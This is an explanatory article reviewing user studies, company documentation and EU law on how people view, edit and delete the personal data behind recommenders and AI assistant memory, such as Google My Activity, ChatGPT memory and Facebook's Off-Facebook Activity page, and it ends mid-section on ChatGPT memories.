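# Transparency and user control over personal data in everyday AI recommender systems: what user studies find about viewing, editing and deleting data

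## What data does a recommender hold, and what can its users do with it?

A recommender system is software that chooses or ranks items for a person using data about that person and others. Map apps use one to suggest restaurants, video services to fill a feed, and shops to decide which products to show first. AI assistants now make similar suggestions in conversation. Because these suggestions depend on personal data, many services give users some way to view and change what the company has stored. Researchers study whether people value these tools, whether they use them, and how they decide what data to share.

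Data transparency means showing users what data a system holds about them and what the company does with it. Data control means letting users edit, delete or share that data, or stop its collection. A service can offer either without the other. For example, it might list every past search without letting users delete any, or let users clear a history they can't read. *Privacy Design Strategies* (Hoepman, 2013), a guide for software designers, lists "inform" and "control" as separate strategies among its eight. A privacy dashboard is a page that combines the two, letting users review their stored data and change or delete it.

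### From stored data to a suggestion

The data a recommender holds about a user includes explicit data, which the user gave knowingly, and implicit data, which the system recorded from the user's behaviour. In a map app that recommends places to eat, explicit data might include saved cafés, a rating for a bistro and a home address. Implicit data might include the searches the user typed and the places they tapped on the map.

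Her phone adds more through sensing, the automatic collection of data from a device. *Beware of the Ostrich Policy* (Viswanathan, 2022) describes a place recommender, tried out in Grenoble, that displayed the user's location, the weather and the mode of transport, all obtained through the phone. Sensing that runs all day also produces implicit data, because a series of timestamped locations shows where she has been.

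A recommender also holds inferred data, which it guesses from everything else. It might infer that a user is vegan from her searches and saved places, even if she never said so. Google's *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* describes a user who asks the conversational feature Ask Maps for a cosy table for four. Ask Maps offers places with vegan options because of what the user has searched for or saved before.

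To make a suggestion, the software narrows a huge list of places to those that are open and within reach, estimates how well each would suit her, and shows the top few. Google lists more than 300 million places, with reviews from over 500 million contributors, so most of the data behind her dinner suggestion comes from other people, and she has no control over it.

Her control over her own part depends on its form. If she typed her diet into a profile, she can change the entry. If the system holds only her visits to vegan restaurants, she can delete those. If it guessed her diet, she may not see anything she can correct. Google states in *Find & control your Web & App Activity* that it can "infer interests from" saved activity. But My Activity, the dashboard where users review that activity, showed raw records and no inferences when Farke, Balash and colleagues examined it for *Are Privacy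 Dashboards Good for End Users?* (2021).

### Six controls, and what each leaves in place

Viswanathan's prototype put six kinds of control on one phone, and between them they cover most of what researchers have tested.

| Control | What it does in the place recommender | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing | Shows her the visits and settings the app holds | All of the data, and all further collection |
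| Editing | Lets her correct a wrong address or visit | Other copies of the same fact, and guesses already drawn from it |
| Deleting | Removes a visit, or the whole history | Future collection, and copies stored elsewhere |
| Downloading | Gives her a copy of her data | The company's own copy |
| Granting permission to share | Lets a friend, an app or another service receive the data | After she withdraws it, whatever the recipient already has |
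| Switching sensing on or off | Starts or stops the phone's supply of new data | The history stored so far |

The last row is the easiest to misunderstand. Google saves activity from Search, Maps, Shopping, News and a few other services under a setting named Search Services History. A user who turns it off must choose between "Turn off" and "Turn off and delete activity". With "Turn off", Google keeps the old record and can continue to use it, according to its *Find & manage Search Services History*. Farke and colleagues had already noted a warning in My Activity in 2021 that disabling collection would not delete earlier data. Google also detaches the history it uses to train AI models from the user's account and keeps it for up to four years, so the user presumably cannot delete that copy from inside the account.

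Location is even harder to switch off with a single setting. Google's Timeline, a log of visits and routes, is off until the user opts in, and users can edit or delete it. But Google warns that someone who pauses or clears Timeline may still have location data in the account, such as precise coordinates attached to photos or a rough area attached to past searches. The list of "places you might like" in Maps draws on Timeline, on search and browsing activity, and on device information such as contacts and calendar entries, and Google's *See places you might like in Maps* lists a different setting for each.

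Google is also gradually replacing its older settings for these services with two independent ones. One controls whether Google saves history, and the other controls whether it personalises recommendations. Turning off the second deletes no data and doesn't stop Google from collecting more. Current location, recent searches and saved places also still shape the results, according to Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services*. A personalisation switch like this fits none of the six kinds in the table, because it changes only how the company uses data.

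Google's My Activity lets users find and delete videos they have watched, but YouTube saves its history under a separate setting from Search and Maps, according to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. Across short-video feeds, the usual tools act on content. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, found that filters that block chosen keywords were among the most frequent options. Some platforms also let users withdraw earlier feedback, which comes closer to control over data.

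AI assistants raise the same problems. AI memory is the set of facts about a user that an assistant stores and reuses in later conversations. In ChatGPT, it can feed directly into recommendations, for instance by adding a dietary preference to a restaurant search. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, correct it, delete items or switch memory off. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes limits to these controls. The summary may be incomplete, and the option "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant bring a fact up less often but does not delete its source. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, so users who want to erase a fact have to remove the saved memory, the original chat and any file or connected app that also contains it. OpenAI may then keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

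### Rights under European law

The law requires some of these controls. As Hoepman recounts, guidelines issued in 1980 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already said that people should be able to view, correct and erase data about themselves. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right to access their data and get a copy (Article 15), have errors corrected (Article 16), have data erased under certain conditions (Article 17), and receive their data in a format that another service can read (Article 20). This last right, called data portability, covers only data that the person has provided, so it largely excludes a company's guesses about them.

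Article 27 of the Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and, where they offer several options, to let users choose between them easily. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, but neither article requires platforms to delete any data.

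Facebook and Instagram offered a chronological feed but returned users to one based on profiling when they closed the app or moved to another section. On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the chronological option easy to find and to preserve users' choice, reasoning that having to choose repeatedly wears them down. Fabbri reports that Meta changed its interface for Dutch users in January 2026 and that the appeal court upheld the order in March.

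The EU is revising several of these laws, but the main proposals have yet to take effect. The Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR and other laws. Member states agreed on a position in October 2026, but White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own. On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned in *Digitaler Omnibus*. The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. It would forbid all traders from designing online interfaces to deceive or manipulate consumers, a ban that now covers only online platforms, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

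### What each kind of study can show

Interviews in which people try a prototype are good for finding out their reasons, including ones the researchers did not expect. In Grenoble, Viswanathan's team gave 12 people aged 19 to 40 an iPhone each and asked them to think aloud while they went through their own data. The researchers picked the suggestions by hand instead of using a recommender. This is called a Wizard of Oz study, a test in which a person does the work that the software appears to do.

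A study this small can't estimate proportions precisely. Eight of the 12 participants wanted no control over their data, but even if the 12 had been a random sample of the public, the true share could lie anywhere between about 35% and 90%. In fact, all were young adults who were new to the city and often searched for places to go. They also used a borrowed phone in a café, so their choices had little consequence.

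Randomised experiments can establish cause. For example, researchers randomly assign participants to an app with a delete button or the same app without one. If the group with the button trusts the app more, by a margin too large to attribute to chance, the button is the reason. These experiments are often unrealistic, since participants may spend only a few minutes with an invented service that holds little data they care about, and researchers may measure the outcome only with a questionnaire.

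A before-and-after survey can be more realistic when it uses people's own accounts. Farke and colleagues asked 153 Google users about their concerns, sent them to their own My Activity page for two minutes, showed them nine of their own past searches, videos and map activities, some of them 18 months old, and then repeated the questions. Because every participant saw the dashboard, the study can't separate its effect from other causes, such as spending half an hour thinking about the subject. Only about a third of the 447 people who qualified finished the study, which required them to install a browser extension that analysed their Google activity, so the sample probably leaves out the most wary users.

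Usage records show what happened on real accounts without relying on what the owners report. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 80 regular ChatGPT users obtained their chat histories under the GDPR's right of access and donated them. The histories held 2,050 memory entries, and only 84 followed an explicit request from the user. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed some, but hardly enough to account for the other 1,966 entries. Interviews could not have produced this count, because few people could say how their assistant's memories came about. The records don't show motive, however. A user who never opens the memory page may be content with it, not know that it exists, or think that looking would be pointless.

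These methods also measure different things, and much confusion in this field comes from treating them as one. "I want to be able to delete my location history" is a wish, "I will delete it this week" is an intention, and only actually deleting it is behaviour. Farke and colleagues' questions about changing settings measured intentions. Norberg, Horne and Horne (2007) used the name "privacy paradox" for the gap between what people intend to disclose and what they do disclose. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since answering a survey question is easy and finding the right menu takes effort.

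People's stated wishes still matter when their behaviour differs, because they can value a control they never use, as they value a fire extinguisher. Low use therefore does not show that the control is worthless to them. A setting may also not reflect a decision the user made. When Google introduced its new history setting, it carried over each user's old choice, so for many people the switch is on because it was on before. Timeline, by contrast, is off by default, so users who have it on have opted in.

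## What do people say when an app shows them their data and lets them control it?

Viswanathan's sessions in Grenoble began as research on how people explore a city. The parent project, Ambient Wanderer, was an app that would suggest places to people while they walked around (Viswanathan, 2020). The team, at a research laboratory of the South Korean internet company Naver, recruited people who had recently moved to Grenoble. Newcomers share some needs with tourists and others with residents, and few researchers had studied them. *Hybrid Wizard of Oz* (2020), the team's methods paper, says the aim was to check whether people needed such an app and what they would want from it. Personal data was a side topic, which Viswanathan presented at a workshop in 2021. The methods paper came out in April 2020, so the sessions are probably more than six years old.

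### Who wanted to see their data, and who wanted control

Before the session, participants filled in a questionnaire about themselves and the places they had visited in Grenoble in the past few weeks. The team copied the answers into the prototype. In the café, participants could see their visits under a History tab and the phone's sensor readings under Settings, and could open a longer explanation of each. Seven researchers agreed on the main themes in the transcripts after five rounds of discussion.

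History therefore held only visits that participants had just told the team about. A real dashboard, such as Google's My Activity, can also include searches from a year ago that the user has forgotten.

Of the twelve participants, four wanted to see their data and control it, four wanted to see it but not control it, and four wanted neither.

Participants who wanted control disliked the idea of an app constantly collecting data, which they compared to stalking. They wanted to choose what it collected and when. Some also had practical reasons for using the switches. One would leave History on to find a place again and remove it when it wasn't useful. Another would turn History off to find something new, so that the app would stop basing its suggestions on past visits. This person didn't mention privacy in the comment that Viswanathan reports.

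The participants who wanted only to see their data mostly thought of it as a memory aid. Two of them wanted it for their own use rather than to check up on the app. One said the list would help months later, when they had forgotten the name of a place, and that they would not touch the on/off switch. The other wanted to go back to places they had liked and to tell a friend about them.

Those who wanted neither had mixed reasons. One did not care, but supposed that other people might be afraid and want to check what they were sharing. Another found the list "spooky" and said, "I'm OK to share everything but don't show me what I'm sharing." After further questions, the team linked the group's refusal to anxiety about how much data they had already given to other apps. Viswanathan calls this "the ostrich policy", after the French expression for hiding one's head to avoid a fear, and credits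 Jean-Michel Renders with the name. It is a form of information avoidance, choosing not to learn something even though it is free and available.

However, the eight who declined control usually argued that it would be pointless. One said that Google already knows where people go, so "a little more is fine". This view is closer to digital resignation, the belief that companies will collect the data whatever people do. The ostrich label covers fear, indifference and a sense of futility, and only the person who found the list spooky really fits it.

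### How much weight 12 people can bear

Eight of 12 is two-thirds. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a margin of error for small samples, gives a 95% interval of 39% to 86%, and the more cautious interval is 35% to 90%. Both intervals include 50%, so the study can't show whether most people want control or decline it. For the four who did not even want to see their data, the Wilson interval is 14% to 61%.

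In the session, eight of the 12 participants declined control and four declined to look at their data. In an online questionnaire a week later, six wanted both transparency and control. Viswanathan writes in the discussion that only half of the participants liked the controls, and that the other half followed the "ostrich policy" of not wanting to look at their data or at the ways to control it. The figure of half matches only the questionnaire.

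The two extra people came from the group that had wanted only to see their data. Both wrote that they had changed their minds after taking part and talking with friends and family. Viswanathan suggests that people like them might start to care more if controls are available and easy to use. That may be right, but two people are too few to show it, because if opinions drifted at random, two people who changed their minds would move in the same direction half the time.

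The researchers had also changed the question. In the café, they inferred each person's view from comments about the prototype, while the questionnaire asked what participants wanted for the data they share with "everyday AI applications" in general. Someone could want control over the data Google holds and still not care about a café demonstration. Still, the comments about friends and family suggest that a view someone gives in a first session may not be settled.

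### Three prototypes with more to control

Other teams have shown people prototypes with more controls, and their participants were much keener.

*Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account* (Harambam and Makhortykh, 2019) reports on four focus groups held in February 2019 with 21 Dutch news readers aged 20 to 65. The researchers showed them a mock news site on a big screen. Its profile page summarized a sample reader's history as three topics, each with a slider for getting more or less of it. Readers could also choose among six recommendation algorithms or use a filter to re-sort the finished list. The articles were filler text, but each change to the settings immediately produced a new list.

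Sinsel, Jansen and Colombo (2023), in *Facebook Data Shield*, built a control panel the size of a person. Ten industrial design students, who all used Facebook weekly and were just under 24 on average, pressed buttons to decide what data Facebook's feed could use. The panel first showed five broad categories of data, and turning a large disk revealed 26 narrower ones, such as likes, age and type of device. A light ran around the rim, getting faster and brighter the more data a student left on, to represent a more personalised feed.

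The most recent of the three is by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender Systems*, which appeared at the CHI 2026 conference on human–computer interaction. They showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok in video calls of 75 minutes. Its data controls had four parts:

- **Data weighting** had a slider for each of five types of data: demographics, search history, interactions such as clicks and viewing time, stated interests, and the activity of friends and similar users. Participants could turn each type up, down or off.
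- **A usage indicator** on each video gave the type of data that had contributed most to the recommendation, with its percentage.
- **Data ageing** set how far back the recommender could look, from the past few days to several months.
- **A data diary** listed what the user had done, such as searching or skipping a video, and how each action had changed the feed.

The mock-up also had an "adventure" feature, which mixed random videos into the feed in a proportion the user chose, and a "disruption" feature, which added videos that went against the user's usual interests or beliefs. "Personal modes" saved a set of preferences for a mood or task, such as relaxing or preparing for work.

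### Data controls as a way to change the suggestions

Wu and colleagues asked 19 participants to name their favourite feature. Adventure mode and personal mode got seven votes each, so at most five people chose a data control. The other 14 may still have liked the data controls, since each person had only one vote, but their choices suggest that they cared more about what appeared in the feed.

Participants also judged the data controls largely by how they would change the feed. Seven liked data weighting because they could, for example, give search history more weight for a focused task or reduce the influence of friends. Wu and colleagues concluded that participants valued it as a way to personalise the feed, not only to protect their privacy. Data ageing was popular for a similar reason, since it could stop an occasional click from shaping the feed for months. Two participants thought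 they might use it in reverse, to revisit old interests.

The Grenoble participant who would turn off History to find something new wanted much the same thing as the people who chose adventure. At one end of its scale, adventure shows the feed that a visitor unknown to the app would get. Four of the 19 had asked for something like it before they saw the mock-up, and one suggested a mix of three-quarters familiar and one-quarter different. For these users, cutting off the data is a way to escape repetitive suggestions, and a button that varied the suggestions directly might serve them better than a history switch.

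The Dutch news readers reacted similarly. They most liked choosing an algorithm, because it took one click and changed the list at once. Three of the six algorithms had character names: the Explorer offered unfamiliar topics, the Diplomat the other political side, and the Wizard surprises. Some readers found these names inviting, while others found them vague and preferred plain technical descriptions. Readers also liked the topic sliders when they could use them to pursue a goal, such as reading more about art. They liked the filter least, because it only re-sorted a list the system had already chosen.

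Privacy played a much larger part with the Facebook panel, as the students' choices show.

| Data category | Examples | Students who switched it off |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Likes, comments, time spent on a post, activity on other websites | 8 of 10 |
| Technical set-up | Type of device, internet quality | 5 of 10 |
| Demographic information | Age, gender, education, relationship status | 4 of 10 |
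| Information about posts | Subject, type, time of publication | 4 of 10 |
| Interactions with the social network | Friends, groups, events, pages | 3 of 10 |

Six of the ten participants considered behavioural data the most personal category. One called collecting it creepy because users don't know what Facebook does with it. Most behavioural data is implicit, whereas users generally type in their own age or relationship status. Students also considered demographic information private, but fewer of them switched it off.

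Most students weighed privacy against the quality of their Facebook feed. One left behaviour and demographics on because they expected Facebook to need both to show relevant posts. The five who used Facebook for entertainment switched off between 2 and 17 of the 26 specific kinds of data. The four who used it to keep up with people switched off 15 to 19, and the one who used it for business switched off everything. These groups are too small to establish a pattern. The students' choices also had no effect on their feeds, because the panel could change only its own lights. Some might have switched data back on if their feeds had become duller.

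### Reactions to seeing a record

Many people like having a readable record of what they have done. The Dutch readers wanted to know whether their reading was biased and how their interests changed over time, and one hoped the overview would keep them from getting lost in gossip. Another thought it only fair to get back the information they had given the publisher. In Wu's study, five participants said the data diary would help them know themselves better, and one compared it to an app for tracking spending. These responses, and those of the Grenoble participants who wanted a list of places, show fairly consistently over several years that people often find a use for their data that has little to do with supervising the company.

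But the diary also raised worries. Five of Wu's participants felt watched when they saw it, or responded with what one of them called "rebellious vigilance". Two said the mock-up made them realise how much platforms know. Others pointed out that the app would still collect and track their data, however clear its explanations were. The most common complaint about the diary, from five people, was that they could do nothing with it. They wanted to edit or delete entries, or stop particular ones from affecting the feed, and one said these controls would make him more likely to use it.

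One participant worried that having so many settings to adjust made her think more about how to improve her feed and less about whether the company sold her data. If that reaction is common, offering many controls could make people less alert to risks the controls don't address.

The longer the Dutch readers looked at the profile, the more questions they had. They asked whether the publisher tracked them when they weren't logged in, and whether it also used data from Facebook or Twitter. Several could not tell what the sliders did to the stored history, such as whether turning politics all the way down would erase the record of having read a lot about it. One reader suspected that the controls would give only an illusion of transparency and control, because the publisher would still make its money by gathering data for advertisers. The interviews took place a year after the Cambridge Analytica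 scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Readers kept bringing up data misuse, although the researchers had not planned to discuss it.

Wu's participants generally preferred to know. One said, "even if it is scary, I'd rather not be in the dark", whereas a participant in Grenoble was happy to share everything as long as nobody showed it to them. However, Wu's participants were reacting to sample data in a mock-up, a set of clickable screens made in the design tool Figma. The Dutch news site used an invented reading history, and the Facebook panel listed types of data but not the data itself. Of the four prototypes, only the one in Grenoble showed people their own data, and a third of them did not want to look at it.

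None of the four showed people what a company might infer from their real data. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) did this with 465 people, using a language model to analyse photos, calendars and contacts from their phones. Seeing the inferences significantly changed their stated willingness to share. People's opinions of a sample screen may therefore be a poor guide to how they would react to one based on their own data.

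### What the before-and-after ratings measure

Wu and colleagues asked participants to rate existing recommenders before the session and the mock-up after exploring it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score rose from 2.95 to 4.63 for transparency and from 2.77 to 4.51 for control. The test statistic for transparency was 190, the highest possible with 19 people, so every participant rated the mock-up as more transparent than the apps they knew. The figures for control imply that 18 participants rated the mock-up higher and one rated it the same.

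The sliders in the mock-up changed nothing, so the whole increase was in perceived control, meaning how much control users believe they have. The comparison also favored the mock-up, because participants had years of experience with the faults of real apps and no such experience with the mock-up. They had also just discussed the real apps' faults with a researcher who went through their earlier ratings with them. Wu and colleagues had no comparison group that saw, say, a new design without data controls, so novelty and politeness may explain part of the increase.

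Three participants said that users could not have complete control because the inner workings of a recommender would remain hidden. Another warned that users would end up more frustrated than before if a platform promised clarity and control but didn't provide them. But two said that knowing the options existed would make them trust a platform more, even if they never used them.

### How much detail, and how often

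People say they want detailed control more often than they use it. With the Facebook panel, ten students made 24 of the 50 possible changes to the five broad categories of data, but only 24 of the 260 possible changes (9%) to the 26 specific kinds. Seven of the ten changed at least one specific kind. Most of these detailed changes concerned the social network, where a student might, for example, find news of events annoying but want to hear from friends. In the behaviour category, students made only three of 70 possible detailed changes, probably because they had already switched the whole category off and felt the same about everything in it.

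Students read the specific labels to find out what a category included, and one felt that the broad categories alone could hide too much. But several felt overloaded when the disk turned. Sinsel and colleagues suggest opening one category at a time.

The Dutch readers had the same trouble with topics. They found politics, sport and entertainment too crude as categories, but one warned that people would give up if there were too many sliders. They also expected to use the controls only now and then. One said choosing an algorithm was for "a Saturday afternoon, not on weekdays", and another would not bother at all, because scrolling past a few headlines was easy enough. Wu's participants likewise saw data ageing as something to use in particular situations, and one suggested replacing the slider with an on/off switch.

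Few of Wu's participants had explored the settings of their current apps. Some did not expect the settings to help, some couldn't find them, and one didn't know they existed. Nine instead tried to influence their recommendations by deliberately liking or watching certain things, and four avoided interacting with posts to leave no trace.

Wu and colleagues therefore asked them how to get people to use such controls. Six said users first have to notice the controls. Six suggested a tutorial for new users, eight wanted guidance to appear during ordinary browsing, and four proposed short prompts, such as a message asking whether the user would like some adventure. To simplify the controls, seven suggested showing a basic version first, with advanced settings behind it, and six suggested a few ready-made modes. Other ideas included tabs above the feed, points for using the controls, and labels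 that mention a goal such as saving time. Five participants objected to leaving this to users at all and thought designers and regulators should take the initiative.

The researchers did not test any of these suggestions, but the Dutch readers had made one of them six years earlier. They wanted the controls inside the box of recommendations because opening a menu every time would be "one click too far".

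A study of screen layouts supports giving people something to do with their data. In *Exploring the Role of Interaction Data to Empower End-User Decision-Making In UI*, Alves, Duarte and colleagues (2026) showed 12 people drawings of a service that records where users click and helps them rearrange their screens. Most could spot useful changes from the click data alone, but most preferred the service to propose a new layout and use the data to justify it. The drawings used invented data and concerned the position of buttons, so the result may not apply to video or news.

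### Why the answers differ

In all four prototype studies, at least some participants considered how data controls would affect the suggestions they got. In the three studies that displayed a history, people found it useful in itself, and some doubted that the controls would give them real power. The studies differ on how many people want control.

| Study | Participants | How they came to take part | What they said about control |
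|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan | 12 newcomers to Grenoble | The team sought newcomers who often looked for places to go | 4 wanted it and 8 declined; 6 wanted it a week later |
| Harambam and Makhortykh | 21 Dutch news readers | Reader panel of a news publisher and a student panel | Strong interest, with some distrust; no counts |
| Sinsel and colleagues | 10 design students | Convenience sample at the researchers' university | All 10 said they would use it |
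| Wu and colleagues | 19 students and professionals | Word of mouth, for a study on improving personalised recommendations | Ratings of control rose from 2.77 to 4.51 out of 5 |

The gap between the students in Eindhoven (ten out of ten) and the newcomers in Grenoble (four out of 12) would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two groups were alike. Recruitment is an obvious explanation. The Grenoble participants only had to be new in town and like going out. Wu's participants answered a call about making recommendations fit people better, and nine of the 19 had studied or worked on subjects such as recommenders, privacy or AI transparency. Harambam and Makhortykh acknowledge that some of their readers clearly had strong feelings for or against the topic. Design students may also be unusually inclined to like a prototype, especially one from their own department.

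The tasks also differed. In Eindhoven, the researchers invited students to set the panel to their liking, so using the controls was the whole task. They then asked how it felt to have the power to determine what Facebook collects, which made it awkward to answer that they didn't care. In Grenoble, participants were trying out a place app and could easily say they didn't care about the controls. Facebook's reputation also gave the students a reason to be cautious that an unknown app from a local laboratory did not.

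To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show the same controls to people recruited for different reasons. But the existing interviews suggest that the reluctance in Grenoble was not peculiar to that group, since some people with more interest in the subject shared it. Some of the Dutch readers would not have made the effort to change any settings, and two of Wu's participants accepted data collection as unavoidable if they wanted personalisation.

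## Does seeing their own data make people more or less worried?

Most of the prototypes in the previous section displayed invented data. Other researchers sent larger groups to pages about their own accounts, and some asked people how worried they were before and after looking. Google users became less concerned after reviewing their own activity, while Facebook users became less comfortable after seeing which companies had passed on data about them.

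### Google users and their own activity

The Google result comes from the 2021 survey by Farke and colleagues, in which 153 people in the United States explored their own My Activity page, scrolling past roughly 100 records on average. They were then shown up to nine of their own records and said whether they remembered each one and whether they had known that Google kept it. Before and after these steps, they rated how concerned they were about the amount of information Google collects on their online activities, and how often they benefited from it.

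A third of participants were surprised, and 54 said the page held more data than they had expected. Almost everyone (92%) remembered a recent search, but only 42% remembered a Maps record from 18 months earlier, perhaps because Google creates some of these records when the person isn't actively using the app. Even so, more people became less concerned than became more concerned.

| Answer after seeing My Activity | Lower | Unchanged | Higher |
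|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about Google's data collection | 61 (40%) | 69 (45%) | 23 (15%) |
| How often they benefit from it | 15 (10%) | 93 (61%) | 45 (29%) |

Both shifts were statistically significant (p < 0.001) on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two answers, with a moderate effect size of 0.32. On both questions, though, the most common outcome was no change.

Participants' comments suggest that they kept most of their objections. The number who mentioned a privacy concern fell only from 79 before the visit to 72 afterwards, and the number worried about the amount of data rose from 15 to 21. Participants mentioned benefits much more often after the visit. The number who mentioned better suggestions rose from 46 to 70, and the number who found their own history useful rose from 15 to 26.

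The questionnaire itself may have prompted some of this. Between the two measurements, the researchers asked whether data collection improved people's experience of Google. They also showed participants Google's reasons for collecting the data, which about two-thirds rated as at least slightly appropriate.

On a standard privacy questionnaire, the participants averaged 5.6 out of 7 for concern about data collection, compared with 5.3 for everyone the researchers had screened. So although only about a third of those who qualified finished the study, these scores don't support the idea that the most worried people stayed away.

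### Who became less concerned

Farke and colleagues then fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how several factors together relate to an outcome. They report that people who began extremely concerned were 303 times more likely to reduce their concern than people who began "not at all" concerned, who had no lower answer to choose.

The published coefficients also seem to mean something different. The model predicts people's final level of concern, with cut-off points rising from "not at all" to "extremely". On this reading, the ratio of 303 means that people who started out extremely concerned had much higher odds of ending up highly concerned. With the other factors at their baseline values, the coefficients imply that these people had about a 75% chance of ending up moderately or extremely concerned, compared with about 1% for people who started out unconcerned.

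The model probably shows that worried people stayed relatively worried, and it doesn't identify a group that the dashboard reassured most. The table's caption describes the scale as running in the opposite direction, but if that were right, most people who began unconcerned would have ended up extremely concerned, which is hard to believe when concern rose for only 23 people. Gender, education, a background in IT and the number of stored records made no clear difference to concern.

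### What they planned to do

The paper's abstract puts the share who would change any setting or behaviour at 25%. The detailed results are less bleak.

| Plan after the survey | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a setting in My Activity | 57 (37%) | 40 (26%) | 56 (37%) |
| Return to review or delete records | 56 (37%) | 48 (31%) | 49 (32%) |
| Use Google products differently | 39 (25%) | 38 (25%) | 76 (50%) |

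The 25% figure matches only the last row. The introduction reports the 37% who would not change a setting and the 26% who were unsure, but omits the 37% who said they would. When the researchers asked which settings people would change, 75 people named one, including some who had not said they planned to change anything. The most common answers were shortening how long Google keeps certain records, stopping collection and deleting data more often.

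People whose concern had risen had 12 times the odds of planning to use Google differently, but this group was small. According to the paper's text, people with many stored records were also more likely to plan a change, but the paper's table shows the reverse, with an odds ratio of 0.29.

### Adding the advertising labels

The team suspected that concern had fallen because My Activity shows no inferences. They tested this in a follow-up study, *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (Farke, Balash and colleagues, 2023). In May 2022, participants watched a short Google video about advertising settings and then took the role of Google's advertising system. For each of up to nine of their own searches, videos and map records, they typed the interests they thought Google would infer. They could skip any record they found boring, generic or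 too sensitive, and 119 of the 170 people in the analysis skipped at least one.

Labelling had no significant effect on concern, which fell for 27 people, rose for 29 and stayed the same for 114 (p = 0.67). The 133 participants who had personalised advertising switched on then looked at the interests Google had actually assigned to them, a median of 180 each. Concern fell for 46 of them and rose for 12, a moderate effect (0.39, p < 0.001).

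The researchers attribute the drop to what they call the generic paradox. Participants had often chosen specific labels, such as the name of a video game or an album, while Google's were broad, such as "sports". People with personalised advertising on wrote 2,615 labels, of which only 700 appeared in their Google profiles. Any one broad label looks harmless, so people worry less, but an advertiser can combine many of them to build a detailed picture of a person.

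This is plausible, but the participants' comments support it only in part. Ten people said the labels were generic, while 21 were less concerned because they thought the labels were wrong. The final question was also narrower than the earlier ones. It asked about Google learning these interests, not about how much information it collects, and some people may mind the learning less than the amount collected. Google replaced the page in November 2022, so users now see a different display.

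In the 2021 study, 40% of people became less concerned after looking at their raw records. In the later study, people also worked out what Google might learn from the records, and only 16% became less concerned, though people did not become more worried overall. This suggests that thinking about how a company uses data prevents the reassurance, but the two studies had different participants and questionnaires.

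### Facebook users and other companies' data

Facebook's Off-Facebook Activity page lists the apps and websites that have sent Facebook data about the user. Arias-Cabarcos, Khalili and Strufe (2022), in *'Surprised, Shocked, Worried'*, asked 100 Facebook users in the United Kingdom to explore their own page in April 2021. They advertised the study only as one about Facebook use, so people did not sign up because of an interest in privacy. The page had been available worldwide for more than a year, but 85 of the 100 had never heard of it.

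Comfort with data collection fell after the visit, with an effect size of 0.45. Participants also trusted Facebook less to use their information predictably, with the average score dropping from 4.29 to 3.81 out of 7. When they were asked to list three feelings, 58% of the words they gave were negative and 20% were positive. Two-thirds found something surprising, most often the number of companies involved. One participant was dismayed to find a bank on the list.

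Their general privacy concern hardly changed, from 5.97 to 6.06 out of 7, but it was already near the top of the scale and had little room to rise. The questionnaire also covers online companies in general. Someone can be shocked by Facebook's list without changing their view of privacy as a principle, so the general scale may be a poor measure of a dashboard's effect.

Most participants said the page had made them more likely to look for information about privacy settings (88%), to choose stricter settings (81%) and to restrict the companies that share data with Facebook (81%). These figures are not directly comparable with the 37% of Google users who planned to change a setting, because a person can truthfully answer "somewhat more likely" without planning to do anything. Arias-Cabarcos and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what people would do.

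### A tracker's view of a week's browsing

Reitinger, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be Creepy?*, set out to provoke a reaction. They showed 13 people mock-ups of ways to display tracking data, then built ten of those that drew the strongest responses. One chart used late-night browsing to estimate when the user went to bed. Another highlighted sensitive topics, such as reproductive health, and the websites connected with them. Others showed the age, income and interests that Google had inferred.

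In the summer of 2022, 200 people in the United States used a browser extension for a week and opened its dashboard at least three times. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions. 62 people got a plain summary of trackers and likely interests, 65 got a more detailed summary, and 73 got the ten new charts.

Among people with the new charts, the share uncomfortable with trackers inferring their interests rose from 50% to more than 65%, and the share who intended to use private browsing rose from 26% to 39%. At the end of the week, almost half of the people with the plain summary were comfortable with such inferences, but less than a quarter of those with the new charts were. People with the plain summary would pay an average of $3.60 a month to stop the tracking, compared with $6.33 for people with the new charts.

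Because participants were randomly assigned to versions, the difference between the groups is good evidence that the display itself affects how people feel, but the effects were small. The researchers asked 13 questions about attitudes and intentions and did not adjust for the number of tests, so one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance. As with the Facebook users, scores on the general privacy questionnaire did not differ.

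People also disagreed about what was disturbing. Of those shown the new charts, 85% found at least one creepy, but no single chart troubled more than 66%. People who went to bed later were no more bothered by the bedtime chart than others were, and people whose data showed more sensitive interests were no more bothered by seeing those interests. A company therefore can't easily predict from users' data which of them a dashboard will upset.

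### Reading ChatGPT's memories

The newest evidence concerns AI assistants and is much more limited. In Entezami and Endres's *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 20 people aged 19 to 36 built a personal website with their own ChatGPT accounts, then looked privately at the memories ChatGPT had saved about them. Six had none. The other 14 generally found theirs accurate, though several noticed outdated facts or details from a single conversation that meant little to them.

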